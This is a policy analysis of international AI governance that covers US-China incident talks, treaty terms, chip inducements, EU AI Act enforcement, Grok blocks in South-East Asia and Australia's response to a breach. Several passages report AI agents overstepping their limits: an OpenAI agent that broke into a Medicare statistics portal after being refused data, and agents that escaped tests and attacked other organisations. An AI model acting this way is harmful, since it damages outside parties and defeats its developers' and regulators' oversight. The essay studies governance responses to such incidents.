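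Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't share information about incidents that its companies haven't reported to it. The channel would also need technical staff, and it would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information they exchanged.

A bilateral channel leaves out other countries that an incident may affect. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Under the September agreement, the United States would not have to warn Australia of such a breach, and would have to warn China only if the U.S. and Chinese governments decided that it met their threshold.

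Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a different sequence to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would begin with narrow rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts. This is easier because each government chooses what to disclose, but neither can check whether the other is holding something back.

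Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. An incident channel could help in a crisis even if it never leads to a common rule. For instance, one government could use it to explain that an attack by a runaway AI agent was an accident.

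### Why neither government is simply non-compliant

In the US-China dialogue, each government can see the other as the non-compliant party. Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and the White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale. China objects to American controls on advanced chips, and Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in September.

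Neither the United States nor China is clearly a violator, since states have accepted so few specific AI rules, and neither is a complete holdout. The United States takes part in several forums but rejects global governance of AI. China supports a strong UN role and has founded its own AI organisation, but it does not belong to the network of testing institutes.

In Verdier's terms, the two countries are more like rival founders than reluctant joiners. Most of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers is in these countries, so a rule that both accepted would cover most frontier development. If a dialogue led them to make the same demands of third states, those states would find it harder to stay out of a forum, even if they had no part in the talks. But those shared demands could also make the forum look like a way for two powers to keep others behind, and governments that resent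 this might refuse to join.

### Two positions on the UN

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Shenzhen he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He therefore seems to object mainly to rules that an international body could write or apply to American companies.

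American conduct in the G20 fits this reading. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to create new institutions to govern AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) points out that the United States was trying to stop the creation of bodies that could write any rules, rather than offering rules it preferred. Canada indicated that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

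China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told a press conference that the talks with Washington were an "important pathway" for global AI governance and that the UN should have the central role in that governance (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Beijing therefore presents bilateral talks and multilateral governance as compatible.

China gives up little by supporting the UN at present, since the UN's AI bodies can't inspect anyone or issue orders. A proposal to let international inspectors into Chinese laboratories would test that support harder. China's partners also want a forum to widen access to technology. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A forum that combined inspections with chip controls could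 therefore meet resistance from Washington over the inspections and from Beijing and its partners over the controls.

### Little exchange with wider forums so far

The bilateral talks have drawn both pressure and ideas from the UN. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had urged the United States and China to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Roytburg observes that when Xi spoke in Washington about keeping AI "under human control", he repeated almost word for word what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. The UN's influence is hard to prove, because the two countries had already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024.

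There is no clear public evidence of movement in the other direction. The AI passages in the September announcements don't provide for sharing incident reports, thresholds or test results with other governments, and accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't describe any plan to do so. The talks have barely begun, so this may only mean that there is nothing to share yet.

Some evidence suggests that the bilateral relationship has taken attention from the G20. According to sources cited by Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, the United States had thinned out the Miami summit's agenda by July and was treating the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi. But this affected the whole G20 programme, not just AI, and American opposition to international AI rules goes back at least to the Paris summit of 2025, before the dialogue existed. The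 dialogue may make it easier for Washington to neglect the G20's work on AI, but it probably didn't cause the neglect.

The two governments could use their direct talks to contribute to a wider forum without giving it authority over them. They could publish their threshold for serious incidents before the UN Dialogue meets in May 2027, so that other states could use the same one. They could also agree to warn any country whose systems an AI agent had entered.

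### Terms for states outside a future agreement

An agreement that limited AI development would also need terms for the states that refused it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, drafted such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to check compliance. The agreement would offer states access and security benefits for joining. Those that stayed out could face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their AI programmes.

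Verdier's model shows how these terms would work together and where they would conflict. In an invented example, a state would gain 6 by developing an AI system that the agreement forbids. Development costs 1 if the state can import chips, and the penalty for staying out is 1. The state is 4 better off outside, so the coalition has to offer it benefits worth 4 to join. If export controls raise the cost of development to 3, benefits worth 2 are enough.

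But joining gives the state access to imported chips again. A member that secretly developed the forbidden system would lose only 1 and gain 5. If it had a 50% chance of escaping detection, the coalition would need to threaten a penalty of 8 to deter it. Without export controls, the benefits would have been worth 4 and a penalty of 6 would have been enough. If tracking the chips reduced the chance of escape to 10%, the penalty would need to be only about 3.6. Access to chips is therefore a good inducement only when inspectors can see where the chips are and how they are being used.

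The draft also depends heavily on both leading powers, the United States and China, joining. A coalition that included them could withhold chips from almost anyone else. If China stayed out, export controls would slow it down, but it is building its own chips and has ordered few of the American H200s it can buy under licence. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If the United States stayed out, the coalition would be trying to restrict the country with by far the most AI computing power. The terms for non-parties are therefore much more plausible for a smaller holdout than for either of these two countries.

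Disruption is the most contentious term. A government can destroy a data centre, but copies of a model may survive elsewhere, along with the people who built it. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 had a further drawback, because Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors and outsiders then knew less about what remained. Disruption aimed at a nuclear-armed state could also start a war.

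Supporters of the draft can answer that a threat of last resort makes the milder penalties more credible, and that no one needs to carry it out if holdouts believe it. Whether the threat is worth the risk of war depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the forbidden systems are. A considerable risk could be acceptable to someone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, but not to someone who expects serious but limited accidents. Most governments have so far behaved as if they held the second view.

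Direct engagement would come before any of these penalties. A smaller state might refuse the common terms because it fears depending on foreign models, or being attacked by a neighbour with better ones. The coalition could offer it reliable computing power or protection, much as the superpowers protected some reluctant states under the NPT.

### What happens when a party leaves

A state could also join, collect the benefits and then leave, as North Korea did with the NPT. The problem would be worse in an AI agreement, because a state under sanctions could keep software and knowledge more easily than it could run a reactor.

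Parties may leave an agreement because they want to build what it forbids, because another party broke its terms, or because a new government never wanted it. Penalizing them all equally would be unfair to a state that had kept its promises and received nothing in return. But a state planning to break the rules would also claim that others had broken them first. A workable compromise might be to stop benefits for any party that leaves and penalize only those that then start a forbidden project or shut out inspectors.

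The remaining members need time to react after a state expels the inspectors. Suppose that the state could train a forbidden model in 120 days with all the computing power it uses. If all its chips are on its own territory, the other members have 120 days. If it rents three-quarters of its computing power from data centres in other member states, those states can cut it off the same day, and training with the remaining quarter would take about 480 days.

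The calculation assumes that training time falls in proportion to computing power and that methods stay the same. If researchers halved the computing power needed, the 480 days would become 240. A required notice period would add time only if the departing state let inspectors stay until it ended. The members would therefore be safer relying on where the chips are than on a promise to give notice.

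### Inducements that can and cannot be withdrawn

| Inducement | What the giver can stop later | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | All further use, almost at once | Models it has already trained |
| Advanced chips | New deliveries and technical support | Delivered chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Use of a model on its developer's servers | All further use, almost at once | Answers it has already received |
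| Released model weights | Later versions | The model itself and every copy |
| Technical know-how | Further teaching | Whatever its staff have learned |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence, so it used an openly released Chinese model instead. The Chinese developer couldn't have blocked that use, or taken the model back from an attacker.

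Chip sales are harder to reverse than access to rented computing power, but easier to reverse than the release of model weights. A government can't easily recover chips it has let a company ship, but they lose much of their value as newer ones appear. Trump has suggested that the United States could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. In a safety deal, a government could supply older chips first and require another round of inspections before supplying each newer generation.

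Access to American chips can change quickly. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. CNA reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

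The American government did not tie the new rule to any breach of an AI safety commitment, so China could not have avoided it by behaving more safely. That limits the rule's use as an inducement, because Beijing has no reason to expect safer conduct to loosen controls if Washington tightens them to preserve its lead whatever China does about safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested keeping chips out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. This might make the talks easier, but it would also prevent American negotiators from offering what China most wants.

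Withdrawing a benefit can also harm the country that provides it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule. In September 2025 the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the following month China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. Both governments shelved these measures under a trade truce. Stopping a benefit may therefore harm the United States even if it can legally do so in a day, and China will consider this when it judges an American threat.

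China also has reason to doubt American promises. Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress in November, and his officials disagree openly about chip exports. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that Trump now has less room to keep his promises. She thinks talks on AI safety have become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Chinese officials don't know whom in Washington they can deal with.

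Some benefits are worth giving even though they can't be withdrawn later. If the United States teaches Chinese developers a better way to test whether a model will resist human control, it can't take that knowledge back if relations worsen, but it would have no reason to, since safer Chinese models also protect Americans. Tests for dangerous skills need more care because a detailed test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, for example, may contain information useful to an attacker. The two governments could share how they design and score such tests without exchanging the tasks themselves.

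## Direct dealings with AI companies that refuse or break safety commitments

Some governments deal directly with AI companies as well as with other governments. In 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok until its owner changed it, Australia confronted OpenAI about a break-in at a government website, and the European Union began to enforce its AI Act.

Direct dealings with a company help a forum more when they bring the company under a common standard, where its competitors have the same duties and a public authority can enforce them. Private terms that apply to one company alone can still prevent harm, but its competitors can carry on as before or ask for easier terms of their own.

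### How a company differs from a state

An AI company usually can't accept a common rule by joining a treaty, the way Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because most treaties are open only to states. A government can instead bind the company by law or contract, or accept a public promise from it. Law is the strongest of these, but it is hard to apply to a foreign company that does no business in the country.

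Access to the market is therefore a government's main source of influence over a foreign company, but the company can respond by staying away. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its upcoming models that handled images as well as text, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. A company that withdraws loses customers, but its withdrawal doesn't protect the country it leaves. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian website was an internal system, so keeping OpenAI's products out of Australia would not have stopped it.

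A company's home government may also defend it. When the EU published its code of practice for AI developers, the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A regulator that confronts a company may therefore end up in a trade dispute with that company's government.

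Companies can also change hands or strategy within months, and a developer's new owners may not feel bound by a voluntary promise.

### The EU's code and the companies that refused it

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to help companies meet them. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all these developers, and its safety and security chapter is only for the few with the most advanced models.

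Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI must therefore use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, and the Commission's list of signatories that September included no major Chinese developer.

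The European Commission had told companies in its *General FAQ* that those that refused to sign would need to demonstrate compliance through other means, while signatories would benefit from greater trust. Its July 2025 guidelines added that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

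The European Commission could not penalise anyone under the EU AI Act until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information that the AI Office sent in late August. In one, the Office asked developers about security, independent testing and how they monitored models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those questioned, but the Commission did not name them.

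Avoiding the informal talks therefore led to a formal demand. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Office expected companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. If he is right, the code sets the level of protection even for companies that rejected it.

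But the AI Office's most serious known inquiry is into two companies that signed. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and it sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

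Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

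It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the Office would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the lawyers' reading prevailed, the EU would have to rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation for some of the most worrying incidents so far.

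On the public evidence, refusing the code has done Meta little harm. Virkkunen named Meta among the developers whose agents had caused incidents, but the Commission has confirmed sending questions about incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had publicly disclosed attacks on outside organisations, so the questions don't show that signing the code made them targets. Meta may also have had to do extra paperwork that outsiders can't see. The AI Office may not have reached Meta yet, since the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

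The Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signed the code, so Meta is legally held to the same standard as the signatories. Whether that holds in practice depends on what the Commission accepts as "other means". If the Commission accepted weaker safeguards from Meta than from signatories, Meta would have a private standard, and its competitors might never find out because much of the correspondence is confidential. The Commission could reduce this risk by publishing a comparison of each non-signatory's measures with the code.

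### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and summoned X to explain. Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices demanding effective safeguards, and it objected that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok later that week.

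In mid-January X announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The Philippines restored access about a week after its block, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Malaysia's regulator said that X had introduced the safeguards it required. Indonesia restored access after X sent a letter listing the steps it was taking, but reserved the right to block Grok again.

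Both governments said they would keep monitoring Grok, but they don't seem to have published any test results. In January, Reuters journalists gave Grok photographs of themselves and asked it to sexualise them, while telling it that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. These tests show that an announced safeguard may not work, but the journalists were in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the results can't establish whether X kept its word in South-East Asia.

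Acting separately had advantages at first. Indonesia didn't need anyone's agreement to block Grok, and Malaysia's block a day later increased the pressure on X. The two governments can't take all the credit for the changes, because British and American authorities also opened investigations that week.

Separate action was less useful for restoring access. All three countries belong to ASEAN, the regional organisation of South-East Asian states, but they reopened on different dates without publishing a common test. Each government that accepted X's measures made it harder for the others to demand more. If they had agreed on one test and one reopening date, X would have had to satisfy the strictest of them. But negotiating this might have taken longer than the blocks lasted.

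X's undertakings covered only Grok, not other apps that offered the same service. The EU later adopted a common rule for every supplier to its market. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the ban took effect almost eleven months after Indonesia's block, and a quick deal with one company can protect people while lawmakers write the common rule.

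### Australia and OpenAI

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was working on a question about medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that the Australian agency kept for tips from the public.

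Australian officials lost time as well. Nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Personal contact between leaders did not speed things up. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach, though Altman may not have known about it.

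Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to help develop ways for companies and governments to disclose such incidents. It also offered technical help, credits to pay for cyber defence, and a task force with independent Australian experts, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

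Altman declined to attend a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even if it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they currently decided for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

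Both sides had reasons to settle the matter privately. The government wanted AI companies to invest in Australia, and the country's land and renewable energy make it attractive for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The government could have accepted OpenAI's offer and left the law unchanged.

Instead, on 10 November Albanese announced plans for safety standards that would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the standards with financial penalties, and that companies would have to report incidents quickly. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. One recommendation is to consider a new criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm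 that it didn't take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

OpenAI will probably go unpunished for the June breach. HeadTopics reports that it broke no existing law, while ABC News says this is unclear. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

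Under the plan, companies that report promptly would receive some protection from penalties. Without this protection, a reporting rule could discourage honesty. In an invented example, a company loses 3 in bad publicity if it reports a breach. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the breach comes out anyway and the company loses 5, so its expected loss is only 1.

A penalty of 10 for failing to report would be just enough to make silence as costly as reporting. If the law also imposes a fine of 4 for the breach itself, reporting costs 7 and the penalty for silence has to rise to 26. If companies that report promptly are exempt from the fine, a penalty of 6 is enough. This exemption matters most when regulators are unlikely to discover a breach themselves, and Australia did not discover this one.

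Australia's dealings with OpenAI have come closest to producing a common standard in response to one company's breach. The government still has to finish the standards, and it plans to present the legislation to parliament in 2027. Until the law takes effect, OpenAI's promises are private terms, and outsiders can do little to check whether it keeps them.

The new standard would also apply only in Australia. A developer whose agent broke into systems in several countries might have to follow different reporting definitions and deadlines in each. Australia and the EU both belong to the international network of testing institutes, which could agree on a single incident report form and a way for members to share reports.

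### How well companies keep the Seoul commitments

The companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks that say what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. Twelve companies had published such frameworks when Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed them in December 2025.

The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

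The assessment covered only what companies had written, so a high score doesn't show that a company kept its promises. None of the twelve frameworks came from a Chinese developer, although Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed the safety commitments in Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a broader assessment the same month. The institute asked eight independent experts to grade eight developers on 35 indicators, such as risk assessment, governance and openness about safety. The experts relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey.

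| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (Google) | Signed (Google) | C |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | D |
| Z.ai | Signed | Not listed | D |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | D |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Not listed | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not listed | Not listed | D− |

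The three developers that signed the whole EU code have the highest grades, but this may be because more careful companies were more willing to sign. The Seoul commitments don't separate good performers from bad ones, since Meta, xAI and Z.ai signed them and received the same grade as DeepSeek, which didn't sign.

The grades may underestimate the Chinese developers, because these companies publish less about their internal safety work and Chinese law already imposes some duties on them. In December 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They had not signed the commitments that most of their foreign competitors had.

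A relatively good grade doesn't guarantee safe conduct either. The two highest-graded developers both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had attacked other organisations. But they may have looked for such incidents more carefully than their competitors, or been more willing to admit them.

### Pledges by parties that cannot join a treaty

The Seoul commitments gave no outside body the right to check whether companies kept them. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, has long experience with pledges that allow such checks. It works with armed groups, which can't join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines because it is open only to states.

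Geneva Call asks each group to sign a standard Deed of Commitment, in which the group promises not to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The group also agrees to report on its conduct and allow inspections. Geneva Call signs too, and the government of the canton of Geneva keeps the document. If a group breaks its promise, Geneva Call can say so publicly but cannot punish it. Geneva Call later wrote similar deeds on the protection of children, sexual violence and health care.

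More than 50 groups have signed the deed on mines, and Geneva Call reports that signatories have destroyed thousands of stockpiled mines and mostly kept their promises. This is partly the organisation's assessment of its own work. Groups that had little use for mines may also have been the most willing to sign, just as states mostly comply with treaties that require little change from them.

Verification has been difficult. In 2009 Geneva Call sent a team to the Philippines to investigate accusations that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a signatory, was still laying mines, but the team could not determine with certainty who had laid them. Some governments have also refused to let Geneva Call visit armed groups on their territory, sometimes because they feared contact would make the groups look legitimate.

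Even so, a pledge by an armed group can strengthen the treaty it can't join. The Sudan People's Liberation Army signed the deed in 2001, and Sudan's government, which was fighting the group, ratified the mine-ban treaty two years later. The rebels' promise had removed one of the government's reasons for keeping mines. In 2018 Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and colleagues modelled this relationship, compared it with data on mines, and found that governments' and armed groups' decisions to give up mines depended on each other.

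Unlike armed groups, AI developers are usually companies that the government where they operate can regulate. A pledge adds little where a regulator can already inspect and fine a company. A pledge could be more useful from a developer whose home government stays outside a forum. A Chinese company, for example, could sign the same testing terms as its foreign competitors and let an agreed outside body check its models, even though China doesn't belong to the network of testing institutes.

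The terms would have to be the same for every signatory, as they are in Geneva Call's deeds, or each company would negotiate its own standard. The inspectors would need permission from the company's home government, which might worry that inspections would reveal technical secrets. If Beijing allowed the tests only in China and only by Chinese inspectors, other governments would need to see enough of the methods and results to judge whether the company had kept its pledge.
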